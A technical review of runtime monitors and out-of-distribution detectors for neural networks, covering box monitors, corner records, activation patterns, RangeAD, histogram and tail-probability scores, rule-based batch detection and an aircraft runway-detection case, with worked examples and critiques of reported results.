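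Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested k-means, the original clustering method, and found that it did worse than complete linkage, which merges two clusters only if even their farthest members are close. A box must contain every vector in its cluster, so one distant vector can stretch it a long way, but k-means uses only distances to the cluster's centre. With complete linkage, using more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but slightly reduced near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class.

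## Empty space inside the boxes: resolution and corner checks

A box checks each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture which values occur together. This is why the lime box accepted a pebble too dense to be a lime. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, by Changshun Wu, Yliès Falcone and Saddek Bensalem, gives a small example of the same problem in a neural network. The network labels six training inputs as class 1, and two of those labels are wrong.

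| True class | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.381 |

For the four members of class 1, the two neuron values rise together. The tightest box around them runs from 0.078 to 0.79 on the first neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 on the second. The box accepts (0.1, 0.7), where the first value is low and the second is high, although no training input is near that point. It also accepts both inputs from class 2, because they lie in the gap between the lower and upper pairs of class 1.

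Clustering the members into two pairs before drawing the boxes would exclude all three points. Henzinger and colleagues had already proposed clustering, but they gave no measure of how much empty space a given number of clusters removes.

### Measuring the empty space

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem supply one by dividing the single large box into cells. If a class has *n* training vectors, they cut each neuron's range into *n* equal intervals, which gives *nᵈ* cells for *d* neurons. (They leave out any neuron whose value never varies.) They then draw the smaller boxes around the clusters and count every cell that a smaller box touches. The clustering coverage is

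coverage = cells touched / *nᵈ*.

The four members of class 1 give a grid of 4 × 4 cells. Each pair's box fits inside one cell, so the coverage is 2/16, or 12.5%. This overstates the space the boxes fill, about 5% of the large box, because a cell counts in full even if a box touches only part of it.

The paper's worked example uses five vectors. Their large box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. Three of the vectors form a tall, narrow box (0.1 to 0.2 on the first neuron, 0.5 to 1.0 on the second) that touches four of the 25 cells. The other two form a wide, flat box (0.6 to 1.0 on the first neuron, 0.2 to 0.3 on the second) that touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%.

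Giving each of the five vectors its own box would lower the coverage only to 20%, but a monitor made of five single points would reject almost every new input. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem warn that very small clusters overfit in this way. Coverage can therefore help detect boxes that are too loose, but low coverage doesn't prove that the boxes are good.

With many neurons, there are far too many cells to count. Instead, the coverage of a single box can be computed by multiplying together the shares of each neuron's range that the box touches. Adding these products for all the boxes gives an upper bound on total coverage, because it counts overlaps more than once. Subtracting the overlap of every pair of boxes from this sum gives a lower bound. On the output layer of a digit classifier, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%.

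### Choosing the number of clusters

The number of clusters depends on τ, the stopping threshold that Henzinger and colleagues introduced. At τ = 1 each class has one box and coverage is 100%. Lowering τ adds boxes, but in the experiments coverage barely changed near either end of the scale.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem use binary search to find the range of τ over which coverage changes. To find the upper end of that range, the search tries τ = 0.5. If coverage there is well below its value at τ = 1, the upper end must lie above 0.5, and otherwise below. Halving the interval seven times locates the upper end to within 0.01. A similar search finds the lower end. Both searches need only the training vectors, so a developer can narrow the choice of τ without any examples of non-members.

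As a second signal, the monitor also draws boxes around the training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the class. It accepts a new input that lies only in a box of correct examples, labels it "uncertain" if it also lies in a box of mistakes, and rejects everything else. In the example, an input at (0.3, 0.3) is uncertain if class 1 has one box and rejected if class 1 has two. If many inputs are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network mixes up the classes at that layer.

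The main experiment used MNIST digits. It needed 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and 12 values of τ from 1 down to 0.01. Building them took about 41 minutes on a PC. The test set had 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST.

The monitors on the output layer raised few false alarms but missed a great many clothes, even though clothes look nothing like digits. A smaller τ could greatly reduce the misses, but it made no difference for classes 3, 5, 6 and 9. The number of digits correctly accepted fell only when τ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. So for many classes, the developer could remove a lot of empty space before false alarms became a problem. Henzinger and colleagues used a τ of 0.07, which is close to that point.

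Wu, Falcone and Bensalem also report that choosing τ separately for each class always gave a higher F1 score than using one value for all classes. Some of that advantage is automatic, since the separate choices can all be the same value. They found no general rule for predicting which layer would work best. The output layer was best for digits, but the fourth layer from the end was usually better when the known classes were clothes.

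### What tighter boxes cost

A simple case shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, and 1,000 training vectors are spread evenly along the diagonal of the large box. The developer splits the vectors into *k* equal groups along the diagonal and draws a box around each group. A new member is equally likely to fall in any of 1,001 places, which are the 999 gaps between neighbouring vectors and the regions beyond the two ends. The boxes leave the *k* − 1 gaps between groups and the two end regions uncovered, so the false-alarm rate is (*k* + 1)/1,001.

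| Boxes | Share of the large box still accepted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The first ten boxes remove nine tenths of the area and add less than one false alarm per hundred members. Going from ten to 100 boxes removes another nine percentage points of the area but raises the false alarm rate by nine points. More training data would lower that rate. With 10,000 training vectors, 100 boxes would reject only about 1% of members.

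Real vectors scatter around such a line and involve many more neurons, so the actual rates will differ.

### Recording which corners hold data

Another approach is to keep the boxes as they are and look for regions inside them that no training input reached. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) focus on the corners. They define a margin of width δ at each end of every neuron's range. A corner is the region where each neuron's value lies in a chosen one of its two margins. They call a corner supported if at least one training vector lies in it, and unsupported otherwise.

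A box over *d* neurons has 2*ᵈ* corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. Each training image can support at most one corner, so the 60,000 images in MNIST leave nearly all corners unsupported. There are too many unsupported corners to list individually, so the method uses a compressed record of the whole set.

To build the record, the program converts each training vector into a string of bits, using the same number of bits for each neuron. With three bits, a value in the lower margin becomes 000 and one in the upper margin becomes 111. The program divides the space between the margins into two equal intervals, which it codes as 001 and 011. For the four members of class 1, with a single box and a margin of 0.05, this gives:

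| Watched values | String |
|---|---|
| (0.078, 0.062) | 000 000 |
| (0.222, 0.162) | 001 001 |
| (0.69, 0.61) | 011 011 |
| (0.79, 0.71) | 111 111 |

The four corners are 000 000, 000 111, 111 000 and 111 111. The training data support the first and the last. The point (0.1, 0.7), which the box wrongly accepted, has the string 000 111 and so lies in an unsupported corner.

The program stores the strings in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that branches on one bit at a time and shares the parts that strings have in common. To test whether the diagram contains a string, the program follows the branch for each bit until it reaches a yes or a no. The test takes at most one step per bit, however many strings the diagram holds.

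The program also builds a diagram of all the corners. The diagram is compact because each neuron's bits are all 0 or all 1. The program then subtracts the training strings to find the unsupported corners.

There can still be far too many of these to test, so Cheng and colleagues keep only those far from the training data, measured by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two strings differ. Under this code, neighbouring intervals differ by one bit, so the distance between two vectors is how many intervals apart they are on each neuron, summed over the neurons. Both unsupported corners in the example are at distance 3 from every training string. To remove corners within a chosen distance, the program adds to the record every string that differs from a stored one by a single bit, repeats this until it reaches that distance, and subtracts the enlarged record from the set of corners.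 If the monitor has several boxes, it also discards corners that lie well inside another box.

The number of diagram operations grows in proportion to the number of bits, but the diagrams can become huge. For example, the Boolean monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka ran out of memory on 84 neurons. The 2022 experiments include a layer of that size, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how long the records took to build or how much memory they used.

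At run time, their monitor checks only the boxes, not the record, and rejects an input if no box contains its vector. The published formula is correct, but text copied from the PDF loses the stroke through the symbol for "there is no", so the condition can seem to reject inputs that lie inside a box.

### Retraining the network on empty corners

Cheng and colleagues use the record to test and repair the network. They took 1,000 unsupported corners each from an MNIST monitor with 40 neurons and a traffic-sign monitor with 84. They drew ten random points from each corner and fed them directly into the part of the network after the watched layer. On MNIST, the network assigned high confidence to points from many of these corners, even though those points were more than 3 away from any training data. An input that landed there would pass the monitor and receive a confident label unsupported by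 training data.

They then retrained the network to give all ten digits equal probability at these points. Only the layers after the watched one changed, so the watched values stayed the same and the boxes remained valid. After retraining, the average confidence at the points was 0.1, as intended. Training accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24%, and test accuracy rose from 98.80% to 98.84%.

The repair therefore barely reduced accuracy, but its benefit is less certain. The results cover only the corners used in the retraining, about one in a billion of the corners in a 40-neuron box. Cheng and colleagues also didn't measure whether the system detects more OOD images. Since the boxes still accept everything in these corners, a deployed system would need a second check that rejects low-confidence predictions.

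It is also unclear how often real inputs reach the corners. Cheng and colleagues first tried to find the part of an image that drives each neuron to its highest or lowest value, hoping to combine these parts into a new image. This failed because the parts overlapped. For example, on a 20 km/h sign, much of the area that raised a neuron's value also lowered it.

They had more success adjusting existing images step by step to bring the watched values close to a chosen corner while pushing the network towards a wrong label. One altered digit reached a corner, and the network's prediction changed from a correct 1 to an incorrect 4. Reaching a particular corner was often difficult when the margins were narrow, but this doesn't prove that no image can reach it.

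### Rejecting unseen combinations at run time

The Boolean monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, first described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), stores the pattern of on and off neurons for each correctly classified training image. It checks every new image against this record and warns if the image's pattern isn't there. The threshold between on and off can be zero or, as Cheng (2020) notes in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, the neuron's average value.

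With average values as thresholds, the four members of class 1 are either low on both neurons or high on both. The monitor rejects the point (0.1, 0.7) because it is low on one neuron and high on the other. But the monitor accepts (5, 5), which is far outside the box, because both values are high. It also accepts the two class 2 inputs in the gap because both of their values are low. Checking the box as well would exclude (5, 5), but the inputs in the gap would still pass unless the box was split.

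Forty neurons have as many possible on-off patterns as the box has corners, so a genuine new digit can easily produce a pattern that never occurred in training. To reduce these false alarms, *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. With 40 neurons, a distance of 2 adds as many as 820 accepted patterns for each stored one. This can make the monitor accept points in the empty space inside the box again. In the two-neuron example, a distance of 1 accepts every pattern, including the one for (0.1, 0.7).

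Later work still uses the binary patterns, sometimes without the diagrams. The 2023 tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* reports that one such detector had state-of-the-art results at the time.

A slight change to a familiar image can switch a neuron on or off, or push a value just over a limit. Cheng identifies the resulting false alarms as an obstacle to using these monitors in automated driving. While building the monitor, Cheng calculates a worst-case estimate of how far slight changes to an input could move the neuron values, and allows for that movement. The monitor then tolerates such changes, but the allowance makes its description coarser, so some non-members that the stricter version would have caught can pass.

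## Counting violations over thousands of neurons: RangeAD

A box monitor normally rejects an input if any watched neuron leaves its range. With thousands of watched neurons, almost every genuine input would put at least one outside its range. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) instead counts the neurons that are out of range and uses the count as an anomaly score.

RangeAD, released in March 2026, is for systems that already run a neural network for another task, such as classification. Developers often add a separate anomaly detector to such a system. This second model takes extra computation, and the inputs it treats as normal may not be the ones the network handles well. RangeAD instead uses values the network already computes.

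### Quantile limits and a count

The developer runs clean inputs, either the training data or a separate set, through the trained network and records the value of every watched neuron. The developer also chooses a share σ (not a standard deviation here). The lower limit for neuron *i* is the σ-quantile of its recorded values, *Qᵢ*(σ), which a share σ of them fall below. The upper limit is *Qᵢ*(1 − σ). With 1,000 clean inputs and σ = 1%, the limits cut off about the ten lowest and ten highest values of each neuron.

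If *nᵢ*(*x*) is the neuron's value for a new input *x*, the anomaly score is

*s*(*x*) = Σᵢ 1[*nᵢ*(*x*) < *Qᵢ*(σ) or *nᵢ*(*x*) > *Qᵢ*(1 − σ)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all watched neurons in all watched layers.

At σ = 0, the limits are the smallest and largest values, so the inputs that score 0 are those in the tightest box. At σ = 1%, one grapefruit among 1,000 limes barely moves the limits, because its measurements are among the values cut off. Quantiles cut the same share from each tail whatever the shape of the distribution, unlike ID3-SD's limits, so they suit lopsided features such as the weights of worn coins.

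Unlike the Outside the Box monitor, RangeAD keeps one range per neuron for all classes together and ignores the predicted label. This can be a problem when there are many classes. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to only one of 1,000 equally common classes. That class supplies 0.1% of the recorded values, so at σ = 1% the upper limit may lie below all of them. The neuron would then count as out of range for every member of that class.

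Here is an invented example with five neurons.

| Neuron | Limits | Genuine input | Unfamiliar input A | Unfamiliar input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 to 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 (out) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 2.0 (out) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.8 to 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 (out) | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2.0 to 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 (out) | 9.0 (out) |
| 5 | 0.4 to 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Score | | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The strict rule rejects all three inputs, including the genuine one. A rule that rejects only scores above 1 accepts the genuine input and rejects A, but it also accepts B. A value of 9.0 against a limit of 1.1 counts the same as a value of 2.0 against a limit of 1.9. Adding up the distances, as Yahiaoui and colleagues also tried, would separate B from the genuine input.

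If the five neurons were independent and σ were 1%, the strict rule would reject 9.6% of genuine inputs and the more lenient rule 0.4%.

### Choosing the threshold

The usual way to set a threshold is to estimate how many anomalies to expect. Hinkamp and colleagues also suggest the simpler option of setting it at 10% of the watched neurons.

With 2,000 neurons, this threshold is 200 violations. A clean input violates a fraction 2σ of the ranges on average, or 40 of them at σ = 1%, whether or not the neurons are related. If more than a fifth of clean inputs violated at least 200 ranges, the average would be above 40. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 20%, provided that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the limits. At σ = 0.1%, the same argument gives an upper bound of about 2%.

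The actual rate may be much lower, depending on how strongly the neurons vary together, which also affects whether adding more neurons helps.

In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (2021), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues had already described a monitor that counts how many neurons "vote" that an input is valid. A neuron votes for the input if its value lies within two standard deviations of its mean for the predicted class, a range that should include about 95% of the class's members. If 40 neurons were independent, all of them would vote for only 13% of members, so the monitor rejects an input only if the number of votes falls below a threshold. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes the same rule as tolerating a fixed number of violations.

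Hashemi and colleagues compared this monitor with Henzinger's boxes on the same four image datasets, setting the vote threshold in each test so that the false-alarm rates were similar. Their monitor's detection was mostly comparable or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) then combined the two methods in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. This makes sense because the clustered boxes reflect which values occur together, while the votes treat each neuron separately.

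Hinkamp and colleagues don't compare RangeAD with box monitors or the voting monitor, and they cite neither. So their paper can't show whether quantile limits improve on the limits those earlier monitors use.

### Older scores that add up features: HBOS, COPOD and ECOD

RangeAD's competitors include three older methods that also score one feature at a time and add up the scores. They give each feature a graded score, whereas RangeAD gives it a 0 or a 1.

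The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS), which Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, introduced, builds a histogram for each feature and scales it so that the tallest bar has height 1. If *hⱼ* is the height of the bar that contains the input's value on feature *j*, the score is

Σⱼ log(1/*hⱼ*).

A value in the tallest bar adds nothing to the score, and rarer values add more. With natural logarithms, a value in a bar of height 0.001 adds 6.9, about as much as ten values in bars of height 0.5. One very rare value can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones, which can't happen with RangeAD's count.

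A histogram can also detect gaps. With narrow enough bars, HBOS gives a high score to the token whose thickness is between that of the old and new pennies, while a single range accepts it. Goldstein and Dengel offer two kinds of bars, those of equal width and those that each hold the same number of examples. They recommend the second kind for data with long tails or large gaps.

HBOS is fast because it ignores how features vary together. On a dataset of a million rows and 15 features, it took 38 seconds, while the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares each point's density with that of its neighbours, took almost 24 hours. But HBOS had an AUROC of only 0.765, compared with 0.988 for LOF, on a handwriting dataset whose outliers were unusual only relative to nearby points.

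COPOD, from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, uses tail probabilities instead of histograms. For each feature, it finds the share of the data at or below the input's value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail). It then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares in three ways:

1. It uses the left tail for every feature.
2. It uses the right tail for every feature.
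3. It uses the tail on the longer side of each feature's distribution.

The largest of the three sums is the anomaly score. The third sum, which chooses the tail by skewness, had an average AUROC of 0.825 across 30 datasets, compared with 0.715 for right tails only and 0.506 for left tails only.

COPOD is named after the copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other, but it multiplies the features' separate tail probabilities together, which is correct only if the features are independent. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, states this assumption explicitly. The two algorithms as printed compute the same score, although the released programs may differ.

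Tail probabilities can reveal small deviations that limits miss. Suppose an input is at the 5th percentile on each of 100 features. It lies within every 1% limit, so RangeAD would score it 0. Its negative left-tail logarithms sum to about 300, compared with about 100 for an average input. But tail probabilities can't detect the penny token, because a value in the middle of a distribution has large tails on both sides.

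### The test on tables of data

The main experiment used 12 datasets from the OddBench collection, on subjects such as baseball, weather and criminal sentencing. Hinkamp and colleagues chose datasets with at least 30 features and more than one normal class. They kept only those on which their networks classified at least 70% of the clean test data correctly.

For each dataset, they trained networks with hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons to tell the normal classes apart, and added the anomalous class only for testing. They set the limits at σ = 1% on the first two hidden layers, which gave between 200 and 2,000 ranges.

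RangeAD uses neuron values from before the ReLU, which would set all negative values to zero. In the small network used to illustrate Outside the Box, the inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0) have the same watched values after the ReLU, but the first neuron's values before it are −0.08 and −0.20. Since −0.20 is below the lowest training value for class B, a range could exclude the second input.

Before the ReLU, a neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. A range on that sum gives two parallel slanted boundaries in the original feature space. A range on a neuron that compares weight with diameter could therefore exclude the pebble that is too dense to be a lime.

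RangeAD's average AUROC was at least 0.79 for all three network sizes. The best of the 18 competitors, an autoencoder, averaged 0.76. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its inputs, and a large error in doing so suggests an anomaly. A lead of 0.03 over 12 datasets is modest, and the selection rules favoured datasets where RangeAD had a good classifier.

RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds to check a whole test set. Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of the sphere method, took 3.7 milliseconds, and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long as RangeAD. RangeAD's time excludes the network's pass over the data, which is reasonable if the system needs that pass for its main task, but a box monitor could exclude it too.

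### What the score depends on

RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than almost all its competitors even with untrained networks, whose random weights made the neurons compute random combinations of the features. LODA, one of the competitors, similarly builds a histogram for each of many random combinations. Training the networks improved detection further, but a good part of RangeAD's performance evidently doesn't come from what the classifier has learned.

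The competing methods appear to have used the original features, so the test doesn't show whether RangeAD did better because it counted violations or because it checked hundreds of slanted directions. Running ECOD or HBOS on the same neuron values would help separate the two explanations.

Hinkamp and colleagues also varied the size of each hidden layer from 10 to 3,000 neurons, which gave 20 to 6,000 ranges. Detection improved quickly at first, peaked at 750 neurons per layer and then declined slightly, although the classifier's accuracy continued to rise. Larger networks have both more ranges and better accuracy, so this experiment can't separate their effects on detection.

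Performance also depended on where the limits were set. Quantile limits reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8. Limits based on the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters) had about the same AUROC but raised many more false alarms. Limits at or beyond the smallest and largest values raised the fewest false alarms at the 10% threshold, but their best AUROC was 0.76, no higher than the autoencoder's, so RangeAD's lead depends on excluding the tails.

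The voting monitor's detection rate on MNIST varied widely by layer. It was 45% on the fifth of eight layers, 69% on the sixth, and about 73% on each of the last two. Combining all four layers raised the detection rate to 80%, but it also raised the share of alarms that were false, from 6.4% on the last layer alone to 9.8%.

### Images and sounds

For images, Hinkamp and colleagues used a Swin-v2 transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. They set one range per neuron, either after each GELU (a smooth alternative to the ReLU), which gives 17,664 ranges, or after each transformer block, which gives 4,416. These totals match the channel counts of the smallest standard Swin-v2, so each "neuron" is probably a channel summarised over the whole image.

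RangeAD sets its limits using 100,000 ImageNet test images. At σ = 1%, an average clean image violates 2% of the ranges (353 of 17,664), so rejecting on a single violation would reject far too many clean images.

The OOD images were astronomy pictures and optical illusions featuring animals. For sound, a smaller network learned to classify city noises such as barking dogs and construction work, and gunshots were the anomaly. The table gives the AUROC for every version. For sound, the values in the first two columns come from convolution layers instead of GELUs.

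| OOD data | GELU, σ = 1% | GELU, σ = 0.1% | Block, σ = 1% | Block, σ = 0.1% | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 0.9893 | 0.9945 | 0.9923 | 0.9937 | 0.9985 | 0.9472 | 0.8830 |
| Astronomy | 0.9625 | 0.9592 | 0.9094 | 0.9090 | 0.4977 | 0.1864 | 0.6757 |
| Both image sets | 0.9710 | 0.9703 | 0.9355 | 0.9357 | 0.6597 | 0.4266 | 0.6833 |
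| Gunshots | 0.8804 | 0.9142 | – | – | 0.6939 | 0.8002 | 0.7927 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds and flags an input as anomalous if it takes few splits to isolate. It did better on the illusions than every version of RangeAD. RangeAD's best version ranked 0.55% of image pairs wrongly, more than three times the forest's 0.15%, though Hinkamp and colleagues call the difference of 0.004 negligible. The forest seems to have worked on raw pixels. If so, its near-perfect score suggests that the illusions differ from the ImageNet photographs in something simple, such as their background.

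RangeAD has a large lead on the astronomy pictures, but the competitors did very badly there. The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.19 means it usually rated an astronomy picture as more normal than an ImageNet photograph, probably because a mostly black picture is easy to reproduce. The autoencoder and Deep SVDD also trained on only a tenth of the images because of memory limits.

The choice of genuine test images also made the task easier. They came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. Most of its images are also in ImageNet's training set, so the network had already learned from them. A fairer test would use new photographs from all 1,000 classes.

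The GELU values clearly worked better than the block outputs on astronomy pictures, but not consistently on illusions. There were four times as many GELU values as block outputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

The gunshot test is harder because it withholds one class from a collection of similar recordings. RangeAD still led by 0.11 at σ = 0.1%, although its network classified only about 65% of the known sounds correctly.

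### The missing comparison with standard OOD scores

None of the competitors in the image test uses RangeAD's classifier. The obvious baseline is the network's softmax confidence, which also takes almost no extra computation, and nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance could use the same internal values as RangeAD. The astronomy pictures and optical illusions in the test are far-OOD. On ImageNet, the box method of Yahiaoui and colleagues did much worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, so RangeAD's 0.97 is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar breed of dog.

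*Monitizer* compares the voting monitor with standard scores on MNIST. The monitor has an AUROC of 0.00 on digits with inverted colours and 0.16 on Japanese characters. An AUROC of zero means perfect separation in the wrong direction, so the table probably has the sign of the monitor's score reversed. Nearest neighbours show the same pattern, at 0.00 and 0.10. With the sign corrected, the voting monitor would score 0.84 on the Japanese characters, close to 0.82 for softmax but well below 0.98 for a method based on the Mahalanobis distance.

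A more detailed score for each neuron can compete with the standard methods. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each neuron's value by a measure of its influence on the network's output, then builds a histogram of these products on training data. For each neuron, a new input gets the full score if its product falls where training examples are common, and a lower score where they are rare. The final score is the average over all neurons. If each neuron scored 1 inside its limits and 0 outside, this average would rank inputs exactly as RangeAD's count does.

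Liu and colleagues compared their method with 21 others. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its AUROC averaged 0.870 over four far-OOD datasets, compared with 0.829 for the best of the twelve other methods in their main table. On one of the four datasets, a set of photographs of places, it scored 0.731, and nine of those twelve methods scored higher.

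## Range and rule checks on deployed systems

Box checks and counts of broken limits each apply to one input at a time. The operator of a deployed system may also want to know whether conditions have changed so much since training that the model's accuracy figures no longer apply. One odd input is weak evidence of that, but several thousand recent inputs can show whether it has happened. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection*, judge inputs in batches, by how often they satisfy each of a classifier's rules.

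### Comparing rule hits between batches

The rules come from the Logic Learning Machine, a program that learns if-then rules from labelled examples of several classes, such as healthy jet engines and engines close to failure. It divides each feature's range into intervals and writes each example as a string of bits recording which intervals its values fall in. It then searches for bit patterns that distinguish one class from the others and converts them back into thresholds. A rule might predict a fault if the engine's core speed is above one value and its fuel-flow ratio is below another. An input can satisfy several rules or none.

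These rules don't come from positive examples alone, because the learner needs both healthy and failing engines. They are discriminative descriptions. The detector built on them does resemble one-class learning, since it uses no OOD examples:

1. Take 50 batches of 5,000 training inputs, and record the share of each batch that satisfies each rule.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of batches, and keep the smallest and largest distances as limits.
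3. In operation, compare the latest 5,000 inputs with each of the 50 training batches. Raise an alarm if most of the 50 distances fall outside the limits.

The limits are again the smallest and largest training values, but of a distance between batches instead of a feature.

The simplest distance, the *l*₁ norm, adds up the absolute differences in share across all the rules. De Bernardi and colleagues give an example with four rules and three batches.

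| Rule | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.211 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.387 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.211 |

The distance from A to B is 0.153, and from A to C it is 0.875. The detector also uses the *l*₂ norm (the square root of the summed squared differences) and a modified version of mutual information, which measures how much one batch's shares reveal about another's. Ordinary mutual information is the same for B and C, because C has the same values as B in reverse order. The modified version weights the probabilities by the average difference in share, so it is near zero for similar batches and larger for different ones. The detector raises an alarm if any one of the measures does.

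### Results on engines, vehicles and network traffic

The experiments used three kinds of data. The first was a NASA benchmark on engine wear, with one set of engines for training and three others as out-of-distribution data. The second came from a simulation of a line of vehicles that coordinate their braking by radio, with communication delays of up to 0.4 seconds in training and longer ones in operation. The third was network traffic hidden inside domain-name queries, which was peer-to-peer in training and remote login in operation.

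| OOD data | *l*₁ distance between training batches | *l*₁ distance from training to OOD batches |
|---|---|---|
| Engines, sets A and C | 0.09–0.20 | 3.16–3.26 |
| Engines, set B | 0.09–0.20 | 1.16–1.40 |
| Vehicles with long delays | 0.02–0.12 | 3.80–3.90 |
| Remote login traffic | 0.002–0.090 | 1.63–1.77 |

The detector missed no OOD batch. Ordinary mutual information, which De Bernardi and colleagues tried for comparison, missed 8% of the vehicle batches.

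The vehicle test doesn't need batches. Delay is one of the features, so the tightest box around the training data has an upper delay limit of at most 0.4 seconds and rejects every long-delay input.

The network data were harder for methods that judge single inputs. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) missed 37% of the OOD inputs and raised false alarms on 32% of the others, even though its training included OOD examples. A nearest-neighbour method trained without such examples missed 94%. When De Bernardi and colleagues gave the same methods the rule shares of whole batches, they missed none. The comparison can't show how much the rules contributed, because it changes from single inputs to batches as well as from raw features to rules. Averaging the raw features over 5,000 inputs might have worked as well.

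The paper's table also gives a false-alarm rate of zero, although its text mentions some false alarms. The paper counts false alarms on training batches. If these batches also set the limits, no distance between them can fall outside those limits, so the rate is guaranteed to be zero.

In operation, the detector adds each new input to the batch and drops the oldest. On the engine data, at least 200 OOD inputs had to arrive before the weighted measure left its limits. A single OOD input changes a rule's share by at most 0.02 percentage points, and if 1% of a batch came from engine set A, the *l*₁ distance would rise by only about 0.03. The method therefore detects a lasting change in conditions but can't stop an isolated OOD input.

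Smaller batches allow faster detection, but the share of inputs that satisfy a rule varies more by chance. If 20% of inputs satisfy a rule, the share has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in a batch of 5,000 independent inputs and 1.3 points in a batch of 1,000. De Bernardi and colleagues report many false alarms with batches of 1,000 engine inputs and advise using the same batch size in operation as in training.

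### Why an OOD input is not the same as an error

The detector flagged all three unfamiliar sets of engines, but the fault predictor still worked on one of them. On set B it missed 27% of faults, not much worse than the 22% it missed on familiar engines, and its rate of false fault warnings stayed at 18%. On sets A and C it missed more than 99.8% of faults. The alarm alone did not show this difference, but the distances suggested it, because set B was much closer to the training data than sets A and C.

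*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. This set can differ from the training distribution, partly because a model may be right about an OOD input. One network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.4% after one step of brightening, 55.2% after two and 37.9% after three. There is no obvious step at which the photographs become OOD, and a monitor that rejects all photographs brightened by one step discards about four correct answers for every error it catches.

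Second, a model may be wrong about an in-distribution input. The paper simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. In half of its 18 tests with novel classes, this detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on in-distribution images. It did even worse on altered images and adversarial attacks. The choice of monitor can also depend on the goal. The Outside the Box monitor caught a larger share of errors than the five other monitors in the benchmark, but it did not have a similar lead in catching OOD inputs.

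The network misclassifies every OOD input from a novel class, because the correct class isn't one of its outputs. For other OOD inputs, a correct answer may still be a poor reason to accept them. The developer needed labels to know that the brightened photographs were safe to accept, and unfamiliar inputs in deployment have no labels.

### Three checks on a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested separate monitors for operating conditions, OOD inputs and model errors. Their system uses YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. All three monitors use ranges:

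- **Operating conditions.** Engineers specify limits for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The monitor compares these six limits with readings from other sensors, not with the image.
- **OOD inputs.** The monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and amount of edges. It fits a beta distribution to each property in the training images and rejects an image if any property falls in an extreme tail. The design follows Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.
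- **Model errors.** A box monitor checks the detector's internal values for each runway it reports. Its boxes cover only the training images that the detector got right.

The first two checks run before the detector and the third runs after it. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted a result as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of images by this strict standard. The first three columns of numbers below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

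| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
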